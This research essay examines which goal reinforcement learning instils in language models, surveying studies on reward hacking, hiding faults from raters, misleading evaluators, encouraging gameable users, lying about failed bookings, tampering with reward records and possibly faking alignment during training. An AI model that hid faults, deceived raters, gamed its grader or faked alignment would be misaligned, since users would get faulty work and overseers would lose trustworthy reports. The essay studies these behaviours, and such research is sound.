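For a model, this suggests asking what it would do if two targets diverged. Suppose it would stop caring about a reward model's verdict if it learned that the verdict no longer matched raters' opinions, but would still care about those opinions if the reward model ignored them. Then its concern for the verdict depends on its concern for the rater's approval, but not vice versa. If each concern would survive without the other, the model has two aims.

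Dretske and Millikan hold that content depends on history, so if two targets never separated in training, there may be no fact about which one the model learned. On Fodor's approach, the model's present dispositions can settle the matter even if training never tested them. Philosophers haven't agreed on an answer. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan said that no existing information-based or teleological account picks out content as precise as we assume mental representations have.

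Knowing an AI's dispositions helps more in predicting what it will do than knowing the correct label for its concept. People can know exactly what a frog will snap at and still disagree about what it represents. Similarly, a trained model will act in some way when approval and the score conflict, even if it is unclear which of them it values. Indeterminacy is a practical problem if the model's behavior fits no single target, for example if it pursues the score when a request is worded one way and the user's approval when the request is worded another way.

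### Many drives that score well together

Mallen uses the word "kludge" for a mixture of motives that together earn a high score. In his example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's rating. An agent with separate drives to pass tests and to get high ratings from the reward model could do as well as one that valued the total, but only if it weighted the two as the reward does.

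Suppose one program gets 0.9 for tests and 0.5 from the reward model, and another gets 0.7 and 0.8. The totals are 1.4 and 1.5, so an agent that weights its two drives equally picks the second program, as a score-seeker would. An agent that cares three times as much about tests picks the first and gets a total 0.1 lower. Training can correct this imbalance. The agent would then behave like the score-seeker until developers added a third component, such as a human reviewer's rating. The score-seeker would take the rating into account as soon as it learned about the change, but the other agent would have no drive that responded to it.

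Motives can also depend on context. Mallen mentions a model from Anthropic researchers that cares about reward hacking when it writes code but behaves well in chat. Højmark and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may track user satisfaction in chat and graders in training-like tasks. If asked for the order-totalling program in chat, such a model might mention the refund fault because the shop owner would want to know. If the same request came with a test script, it might check only whether any test included a refund.

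This could be one aim, to satisfy whoever or whatever is judging, or two aims that alternate. On a task that resembles neither chat nor coding, a model with the single aim would look for the judge, while a model with two aims might do what it would do in the most similar familiar context.

A long enough list of context-dependent motives can fit any behaviour. Mallen accepts this and thinks it useful, because it lets him describe habits and goals in the same terms. But it also means that a list of motives drawn up after observing the behaviour explains very little. The view is informative only if it predicts where the model's choices will stop fitting one target.

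### An assistant that misunderstands its users

A model's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its desires, and training can change either. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that handles refunds, but a faulty test expects the total without them. A well-meaning assistant includes refunds and fails the test. In a footnote to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen suggests that training might make such a model believe the developers wanted it to pass faulty tests, rather than give it a desire to pass them.

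Mallen's Redwood Research essay describes an assistant that has come to think users want whatever training rewards. Such an assistant could arise in this way. It would leave out refunds, but might put them back if the owner explained that the test was wrong.

If the assistant held its belief stubbornly, it would be hard to tell apart from a model that valued the grader's verdict. It might decide that the owner was only being polite, or that people always want their tests to pass, whatever they say. If no evidence about users could change its mind, "it wants to help users but misunderstands them" and "it wants to pass tests" would predict the same behaviour. An assistant that listened to the owner about refunds but misread users about formatting would have a more ordinary mixture of good intentions and mistaken beliefs.

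### What would count against the view

The view that there is no single target would be hard to defend if a model kept choosing the same target when the targets conflicted, across situations that differed from one another and from training. A model that always favoured the rater's approval over the grader's verdict when writing code might only have a habit specific to coding. The case for a single target would be much stronger if the model did the same when giving medical advice, when writing poetry and with a kind of grader absent from its training.

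Turner (TurnTrout) sets out such a standard for the score. He would accept that he was wrong if a published result showed a model choosing reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, and trying to influence the reward signal itself. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction or demonstration telling the model to maximise reward.

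This standard covers only one of the four targets. A model that consistently chose the rater's approval over both the score and the completed task would never meet the standard, but it would still be evidence against the view that models have no single target.

Inconsistent choices are harder to interpret, because a model with one target might choose differently in two situations if it misjudged what the grader would reward in one, or didn't notice that the targets conflicted. The evidence for many drives would be stronger if the model correctly predicted the score and the rater's reaction both times, and still pursued the score in one situation and the rater's approval in the other.

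## Which target training rewards when they come apart

A conflict between two targets affects training only if it occurs often enough and changes the score enough to move the weights. The order-totalling program shows how much conflicts can differ in their effect on training. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

Suppose the model has noticed the refund fault and has no time to repair it. If it admits the fault, it earns 0.6. If it hides the fault, it earns 0.9 when the rater misses it and 0.1 when the rater notices. When the rater notices with probability $q$, hiding earns on average

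$$0.9\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q = 0.9 - 0.8q,$$

which is more than 0.6 whenever $q$ is below 0.375. With a rater who notices one such fault in five, hiding earns 0.74 and training makes it more likely. With a rater who notices nine in ten, hiding earns only 0.18 and training favours the admission.

Some faults are easier to spot than others, and a capable model may know which. Suppose that raters notice half of its faults with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.9:

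| What the model does | Faults raters tend to miss | Faults raters tend to notice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always admits | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always hides | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Hides only what raters tend to miss | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Raters here notice 55% of faults overall, so hiding every fault is a bad policy, but hiding only the ones they tend to miss still scores better than honesty. A model that valued informed approval would admit every fault and lose 0.14 on each of those. A model that valued the rater's approval, the grader's verdict or the score would hide them, so training works against informed approval but doesn't favour any one of the other three.

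Now suppose the model sometimes gets a chance to alter the record and give itself 1.0. The chance arises in one episode in 10,000, and the model tries it one time in 1,000. Compared with the 0.74 from hiding a fault, the expected gain per episode is

$$(1.0 - 0.74) \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.000000026.$$

This is about five million times smaller than 0.14, and a training run of a million episodes would probably contain no attempts. On these numbers, the rater's approval often differs from informed approval during training, while the score hardly ever differs from the verdict. The verdict rarely differs from the rater's approval when the rater grades directly, but it differs constantly when the grader is a reward model that gives higher scores to text with triple spaces.

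### Days on which the reward is reversed

One of Cotra's critics described how developers could accidentally make a model care more about the score. If they sometimes announced that today is "opposite day" and flipped the sign of the reward, the model would get reward for making people sad. It would then learn to care about reward itself rather than things that normally go with it, such as happy people. The critic expected reward to conflict with those things only because of operator error, cosmic rays or other very rare events.

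Cotra and the critic could both be right, because the small gains from flattery that Cotra describes involve a different kind of conflict. On opposite day, the score conflicts with people's approval. In Cotra's examples, such as telling evaluators what they want to hear, the approval people give conflicts with the approval they would give if they knew more.

Reversed days would have a large effect even if they were rare. Suppose a pleasing answer normally earns 0.9 and an upsetting one −0.9, and developers reverse the reward on 1% of days. A model that always pleases people averages 0.882, while a model that follows the score averages 0.9. The difference of 0.018 is about 700,000 times the gain from altering the record. But if no announcement let the model tell which days were reversed, the reversals would only weaken the usual training signal.

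But even announced reversals wouldn't clearly produce a model that valued the score. The model could learn to treat the announcement as an instruction to do the opposite of what it usually does. Where the reversal happens also matters. If the software flips the number after a judge has graded the answer, the score differs from the verdict. If developers instead tell the judge to prefer upsetting answers, the score and the verdict still agree. A rater who knew about the reversal might also approve of a rude answer because the exercise called for one.

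### What raters cannot see

Assistants now search the web and run commands, and raters often see only part of this work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in that situation. Let $s$ be what the assistant actually did and $O(s)$ the part that the rater sees. From this the rater forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability that the assistant did $s'$. If $G(s')$ is how good the rater would consider $s'$, the rater's feedback reflects

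$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

Ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons provably favours whatever makes $G_{\text{obs}}$ highest on average, provided that the same actions always look the same to the rater. It therefore rewards the rater's approval, whereas $G(s)$ is closer to informed approval.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. When the log shows no error, the rater assigns some probability to the assistant having hidden a failed installation, and the rest to it never having attempted one. If the rater's probability of a hidden failure is too low, suppressing errors becomes the best policy. This is the same kind of threshold as the 0.375 above, and in simulations the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

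A rater can also be too suspicious. If a silent log makes the rater think the assistant skipped a step, the assistant gets a higher rating by producing long logs, even though the rater would prefer not to read them. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification". They use "deceptive inflation" for gaining approval by making the rater overestimate the work. Under their assumptions, a policy that is best for RLHF but not truly best must show at least one of these behaviours when compared with a truly best policy that RLHF doesn't favour. For example, a shop owner who asked only for a daily total might get a reassuring lie about refunds from one assistant (deceptive inflation) and forty pages of test results from another (overjustification).

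Developers might correct for what raters don't see by taking the raters' beliefs into account. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best action, while a version that did this found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't fully determine what the rater wanted. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not errors were suppressed, developers can't learn from any number of ratings whether the rater minds the suppression.

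### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the work of two language models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the first against reward models based on human judgements. They had too few human ratings to do the same for the second, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own. After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

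| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general chat | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct. The student evaluators were still trying, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one. In one case, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while a wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3% of the full set.

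The reward for programs also tracked the evaluators' judgements more closely than it tracked actual correctness. Its correlation with those judgements was 0.59, while the correlation between the judgements and actual correctness was 0.49. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often.

The researchers suggest that the programming model may have learned to anticipate the tests that people write. But a model trained to pass two easy tests would tend to pass other easy tests even if it had learned nothing about the people who write them.

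### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most of these users were played by the same small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to use drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

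The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful advice could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This is another case of selective hiding, but it depends on which users are gullible rather than which faults are hard to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. In ordinary RLHF, a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

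Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant then steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped little with the therapy chatbot, even when that data made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

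When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in private before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The model seemed to be defending whatever training had rewarded, even if it had to misread the user's situation to do so. Its stated concern for the user therefore may not mean that it valued something like informed approval.

In a recent follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to prosecute historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, before a juror played by a larger model. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the accused was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented claims. With a stubborn juror,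 these rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also invented more claims when playing a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained in.

Part of the increase in invented claims may be confusion rather than deliberate lying. Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether the invented claims were true, and as training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same claims as false. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, and the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty combined guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones. Teaching the models to detect inventions did not reliably help.

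### From flattery to altering the reward

A model that values the rater's approval has a motive to flatter but no motive to change a stored score. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues investigated whether training that rewards flattery can still lead a model to alter its reward. According to Wen and colleagues, the rewards were deliberately flawed to guide the model towards known forms of misleading behaviour, including flattery, and the model could reason in private. Williams and colleagues note that the training sequence was carefully crafted and that the model tampered with its reward only very rarely.

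Such cases show that flattery and tampering can share a cause, perhaps a general habit of looking for whatever raises the mark. They don't show that training on flattery usually creates a concern for the score. The cases are also rare, which is consistent with the tiny gain in the illustration.

That gain depends on how often the model can tamper and how often it tries, and both rates can be far higher in coding tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) describes an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or manipulate the code that checks the answer. Even when only 1% of the worked examples used in earlier training contained reward hacking, the model learned it, and it resurfaced during reinforcement learning. If the refund model could alter its record in every episode and tried one time in 100, the expected gain would be 0.0026 per episode, 100,000 times larger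 than before.

Some common hacks also make the score differ from the verdict without editing any records. The coding environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) contains 103 problems with incorrect tests, and a program that would fail the tests can earn reward by quitting before they run, because the software counts it as a success. *Shallow Beliefs* also addresses a newer version of Denison's question, whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. The researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the misbehaviour from spreading.

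Hacks can also persist through training without earning reward. *X-Coder* (2026) examines 700 answers from a coding model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a hack, usually sample inputs and outputs copied into the program, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. These failures don't rule out that the model values the grader's verdict, since a model with no solution loses nothing by guessing, but they make it unsafe to infer this from the hacks alone.

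### Ratings given after the outcome

If the problem is that raters approve before they know the outcome, developers could ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant that knew each product's features when the customer did not. Under ordinary training, a simulated customer rated the conversation immediately. Under the new method, the customer decided what to buy, a language model simulated the result, and the customer then rated the conversation. By then, a customer who needed an 8K television would know whether the one they bought was 8K.

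Under this method, the assistant gains much less by raising false hopes, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it told the customer. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, as long as the assistant's words don't influence the inaccuracies.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the trained assistants. They measured benefit on a scale where buying nothing counts as 0, an unsuitable product as −1, and the cheapest suitable product as 1.

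| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants almost equally at first, so developers could hardly have told from immediate ratings which one was better. The effect also appeared outside shopping. On a benchmark of made-up claims, the assistant trained on later ratings averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 before training. It improved much less on sycophancy.

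Even a later rating comes from someone who knows only part of the truth. In the study with people, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that talked a customer out of a good purchase could keep that customer's approval. A rating of the order program after a month of sales would expose the refund fault only if somebody had returned something and checked the total.

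### Reward hacking with correct labels

Better raters also don't guarantee a better reward model. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that a reward model trained on perfect ratings can still misjudge unusual outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pushing for a high predicted reward could lower true quality even when the labels had no errors, although label errors made the drop worse. In these cases the grader's verdict differs from the rater's approval even though the rater made no mistake.

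Ariana Azarbal and colleagues report a more surprising result, obtained without a reward model, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones. The model wrote special cases 28% of the time. They discarded those answers, removed the instruction from the prompts, and trained the model to reproduce the 146 honest solutions that remained, along with the reasoning that led to them.

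After training, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind, although every program it had trained on was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell. The reasoning in the honest answers probably explains the difference. About half of the answers mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Without the instruction, the model was learning to think about passing tests unprompted, and on some new problems it cheated to pass them.

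The result calls for caution because the experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and covered only one coding setting and a multiple-choice variant of it. The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same examples, though still more than when the instruction stayed in. Nobody had yet trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

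Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, sees it as evidence for his view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to an output. A commenter pointed out that the experiment strengthened written reasoning, which was part of the training text. Turner's view also covers computation that never appears in the text, and training could make the same words more likely through a different computation from the one that originally produced them.

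Correct answers can hide bad reasoning in ordinary reinforcement learning as well. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that earn reward by guessing on questions with few possible answers. Their accuracy rises sharply on the training questions but stagnates or fluctuates on new ones. The grader marks every answer correctly, yet it rewards guessing instead of the reasoning developers wanted.

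### Whether better ratings change the target

If raters notice nine faults in ten and the model can't tell which faults they will miss, a model that values the rater's approval will admit its faults, just like a model that values informed approval. Both get the same score, so training favours neither target. The model's behaviour has improved, but what it values may not have changed.

Better ratings could still affect the target if they come early in training. A model that doesn't yet value anything might learn to care about honest work if honest work predicts its score as well as anything else does. Once the model values the rater's approval, careful raters mainly teach it to be careful. Rewarding good answers can also strengthen a bad motive if the model thinks about the grader while working them out, as in Azarbal's experiment.

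The results from Liang's group could reflect a change in what the assistant values or in what it believes. An assistant that stops inventing facts in areas where it never trained has learned more than a rule about televisions. It might now value what customers would think if they knew the truth, or it might have learned that customers usually find out.

Some grading errors matter less than others. *X-Coder* estimates that 5.27% of its test labels are wrong, but all eight answers to each problem are scored on the same tests, so errors that shift all eight scores equally partly cancel out when the update compares them. Training rewards the targets differently when an error favours one answer over another, as when a missing refund test gives a quick, faulty program the same score as a careful one.

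Wen's group avoided the rater's mistakes by rewarding true correctness instead of the rater's judgment. For programs, correctness meant passing a full set of tests, 34 on average. This training gives a model less reason to learn to please people, but just as much reason to care about passing tests. If nobody had written a test for refunds, the model could leave them out of a program without ever having deceived anyone.

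## Whether concepts from pretraining decide the target

When two targets would earn a model the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one it acquires. One hypothesis is that the model acquires the target whose concept is already more available to it. That would depend largely on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to continue ordinary text. A model that had read far more about satisfied customers than about scores in training software would then be more likely to want to please the shop owner than to want a high score.

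### How an existing concept gets a head start

Finetuning starts with a network that already computes many things, and it changes how strongly each of them affects the output. Let $v_i$ be how strongly the network represents concept $i$, and $u_i$ how much weight that concept has in choosing an answer, so that the concept contributes $u_i v_i$ to the choice. Suppose two concepts always favour the same answers, and training changes only the $u_i$. Each update then gives

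$$\Delta u_i \propto v_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta(u_i v_i) \propto v_i^2.$$

If the model represents the reader's pleasure ten times as strongly as the score, the first concept gains influence a hundred times as fast. Once the model reliably gives answers that earn reward, the updates become small, so the weaker concept may never catch up. Real networks are much more complicated, but the example shows how a rewarded behaviour can become attached to an idea the model already has.

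Reinforcement learning adds a second advantage because, as in Turner's pizza example, it strengthens thoughts the model already has.

### Three meanings of "available"

A concept might be available to a model because it is frequent in text, because a network can represent it simply, or because the model associates it with itself. These factors can favour different targets. Human approval is much more common in text than reward signals, which appear mainly in technical and AI safety writing. But that writing is about AI systems, so a model that has learned to represent itself as an AI system may associate reward more closely with itself.

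It is also hard to judge which target is simpler. A score is easier to describe than a person's approval, but the model has already learned a lot about people from predicting dialogue.

Informed approval usually appears under other names, such as conscience or professional standards, and in remarks like "you wouldn't thank me if you knew". A surveyor who reports damp that the buyer would never have noticed is acting on something like it. Readers of fiction also have to keep track of what a character would feel on learning the truth.

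| Target | Frequency in text | Ease of representation | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Low outside technical and safety writing | Simple to describe, but its source is hidden | Strong, since this writing often describes AIs as maximising reward |
| The grader's verdict | High for exams and contests, low for automated graders | Needs a sense of what each grader marks highly | Fairly strong, through writing about tests of AI |
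| The rater's approval | Very high | Needs a model of a person, which predicting dialogue helps to build | Fairly strong, through assistants that try to please their users |
| Informed approval | High, under other names | Also needs the facts that the person lacks | Depends on how often text describes AIs as honest advisers |

These are rough judgements, not counts. They suggest that the rater's approval is the most likely target if what matters most is how often a concept appears in pretraining, and that the score is a more likely target if the model's idea of itself matters most.

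### Documents about an AI that wants reward

A 2025 Anthropic experiment helps separate the effect of how often a concept appears in training from the effect of the model's idea of itself. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of invented documents and trained copies of several pretrained models on one set or the other. In the first set, Claude tries to do what users intend and never reward hacks. In the second, Claude aims to maximise its reward above all else and reward hacks whenever it can. Neither set demonstrates reward hacking, and both use words related to it about equally often.

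The researchers then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as reviewing a phone favourably from its specifications. They recorded how often the models reward hacked and how often their written reasoning was about getting reward. The table gives the results for the two most capable models.

| Model and measure | Before the documents | After reading that Claude never hacks | After reading that Claude maximises reward |
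|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Both sets of documents made the models reason about reward more often, but the second had a much larger effect. What the documents claimed about Claude therefore mattered more than how often they mentioned reward. After light training on answer format, Haiku models trained on documents about a reward-maximising Claude were also more likely to give political answers that matched the user's views, which looks like approval-seeking.

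The figures for reward hacking are harder to interpret, because the documents also changed what the models believed would earn reward. The first set described Anthropic's training environments as completely secure, and the second described them as vulnerable. A model that had valued reward all along would cheat less after the first set and more after the second. The increase in reasoning about reward is therefore better evidence of a change in motive.

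More realistic training afterwards removed most of the effect. Attempts to overwrite the test code, which were already rare, fell to about zero. The increase in reasoning about reward shrank to less than one percentage point under several of the training methods.

However, the documents could still influence a model after their effect seemed to have gone. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first gave the models supervised training, after which they reasoned little about reward. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both proper solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on documents about a reward-maximising Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often. The reward was the same for every model, so the documents probably account for the difference. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and they used far more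 text on this one subject than is normal at the end of pretraining.

### What pretraining text says about AI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a worry known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Ordinary training text includes many stories of humans losing control of malicious AI, and agents that learn from these stories how people expect AIs to behave might come to behave that way.

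In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imagined situations, such as designing a successor that would be loyal either to the developers or to the model itself. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding stories of misaligned AIs raised it to 51%. Adding stories of AIs that behaved well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

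The stories of good behaviour often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. They made harmful actions appear more often in the training text, yet the model chose such actions less often. If the availability hypothesis is right, a concept's availability therefore depends less on how often it appears than on whether the text presents it as something an AI acts on.

The differences partly survived after all the models were trained further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the positive stories chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour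 may make it easier for later training to target. A concept learned in pretraining can therefore help later training discourage a behaviour as well as encourage it.

Anthropic tested whether more finetuning would remove the effect of training a model on documents about how it should behave and why. Models trained on these documents and then finetuned on examples of good behaviour did better than models that had only the finetuning, at every number of finetuning examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000. But the finetuning supported what the documents described, so this doesn't show what would happen if the two conflicted.

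These studies measure good and bad behaviour in general. A model that declines to build a disloyal successor might do so to win the rater's approval, to get a high score or for some other reason, so the results support the hypothesis only indirectly.

### The same behaviour with a different explanation

Two teams found in 2025 that changing the explanation for a behaviour can change what a model learns from it. In their method, which they called inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, train on the same answers as before, and remove the request when they use the model.

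In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on hacks, programs that passed a visible test by returning its expected answer and so failed on other inputs. In some copies of the training data, the prompt asked for that kind of program. Models trained with this request later hacked less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same answers without it. With two of the four requests tried, the model did better than before training, although every program it had trained on was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write any C#, helped much less.

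The availability hypothesis may explain this. Without the request, the programs fit the idea that only passing the test matters. With the request, they also fit the idea of doing what the user asks, which the model probably already has, so training can strengthen that idea instead of a general concern with tests.

The method also worked on flattery, though less reliably. Wichers's team trained a model to praise users and confirm their answers to arithmetic problems. The users' answers were always correct in the training data, but the trained model also agreed with wrong ones. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

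Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already makes the model likely to behave that way, training should change its general behaviour less. Instructions that didn't describe the behaviour had little effect.

To test the role of earlier associations, Tan's team taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Starting each prompt with "You are Bob" worked about as well as telling the model that it always spoke Spanish at keeping it from learning to speak Spanish in general. Before the model learned about Bob, his name would not have accounted for the Spanish in the answers. The prompt about Alice had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

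Both teams used supervised training on fixed answers. For reinforcement learning, Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training on open reward hacking can make a model treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task, and misbehave on unrelated prompts. They also cite it as evidence that inoculation partly prevents this.

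Inoculation may partly hide the unwanted behaviour instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code under a prompt describing the model as malicious and evil. These models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones.

### Whether long training overrides the starting concepts

An available concept might only give a target a head start. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds that a model thinks about reward by a factor $k$. After $t$ steps,

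$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \cdot k^t.$$

If thinking about reward brings no extra reward, $k$ is 1 and the odds stay where they started. If it helps slightly and $k$ is 1.01, the starting odds soon stop mattering much. The documents in the Anthropic study raised the share of the XL model's answers that reasoned about reward from 0.5% to 7.3%. With $k$ at 1.01, a model starting at 0.5% would reach any given level only about 280 steps later than one starting at 7.3%.

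On this simple model, pretraining matters more when two targets rarely conflict in training. Raters' oversights already push training away from informed approval, so even if pretraining made the idea of conscience readily available, the AI might not keep valuing informed approval for long. The score and the verdict almost never conflict in ordinary training, so pretraining can have more influence on which of them the AI values. But ordinary text rarely distinguishes them either, so pretraining may not favour one over the other.

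Højmark and colleagues expect continued reinforcement learning to make models more likely to track their graders, for much the same reason Mallen gave for the growth of general habits. This tendency generally rose during training in an OpenAI model they studied. They also expect models that better understand their situation to discover this strategy more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

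A capable model also has reason to represent everyone involved in its work. A coding agent has to work out what its user means, what the tests check and what its developer's instructions allow. If it represents all of them well, it matters less that graders were rare in its pretraining data. But a model can represent what someone wants without wanting it too, just as a chess player can predict an opponent's moves without wanting the opponent to win. It could understand its grader perfectly and still think of itself as working for the user.

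Some evidence suggests that post-training eventually outweighs concepts from pretraining. Ordinary post-training removed most of the effect of Anthropic's documents. In early experiments by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation seemed to become less effective with longer training, and the researchers think training may gradually override the model's original understanding of the instruction.

However, the effects that survived in Anthropic's study tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised training uses answers from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, which already reflect the text it was trained on. Further training might also fail to change a target once the model has it. Tice and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might recognise that it is in training and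 pretend to have the values its developers want so that it can keep the ones it acquired earlier.

### Varying the documents and holding the reward fixed

Researchers could decide between these views by training copies of one model on different documents and then training them all with the same reward. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new word to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained some copies on documents in which AIs misbehave in various ways, but only in a mode named by that word. They trained other copies on documents in which the mode had a harmless effect, such as making an AI relate every question to baking.

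The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice about money, health and extreme sports, with prompts that placed the model in the special mode. Afterwards they tested it without the word. The copies trained on text about various kinds of misbehaviour rarely misbehaved outside the mode in any training run. The misbehaviour often spread outside the mode in the copies trained on text about baking or another harmless effect. Both groups received the same reward, so the earlier text changed what they learned from it.

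The result has limits. In a supervised version of the experiment, telling a model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%, although the prompt didn't contain the new word. The method also didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model. Risky advice is not one of the four targets, so O'Brien and colleagues showed that documents can affect what a model learns from a reward, but not that documents can decide which kind of approval it values.

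A more direct experiment would train four copies of a model, each on a set of documents describing AI assistants as valuing a different one of the four targets. All four sets should mention every target equally often and give the same account of what graders reward. Otherwise a difference in behaviour might come from different beliefs about how to get a good mark, as it might have in Anthropic's study. The copies would then go through the same long reinforcement learning, on tasks where pursuing any of the four targets earns equal reward, and researchers would check at intervals what each copy did when the targets conflicted.

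If the copies continued to follow different targets however long training lasted, that would strongly support the availability hypothesis. Gradual convergence on one target would mean that training had overridden the effect of the added documents. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a small, known share of tasks on which one target earned more reward, to find out how large that share must be to cancel the documents' effect. A copy trained on none of the added documents would show which target a model tends to follow after ordinary pretraining.

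## Tests that would tell the targets apart

To find out which target a model values, researchers need a situation in which two targets favour different choices and which the model believes is real. If a repaired order program would please the rater, satisfy the judge and earn the top score, a model that repairs it could value any of the three. If researchers tell a model that nobody will find the refund fault, but it suspects that they are watching, it will choose as if somebody might find it.

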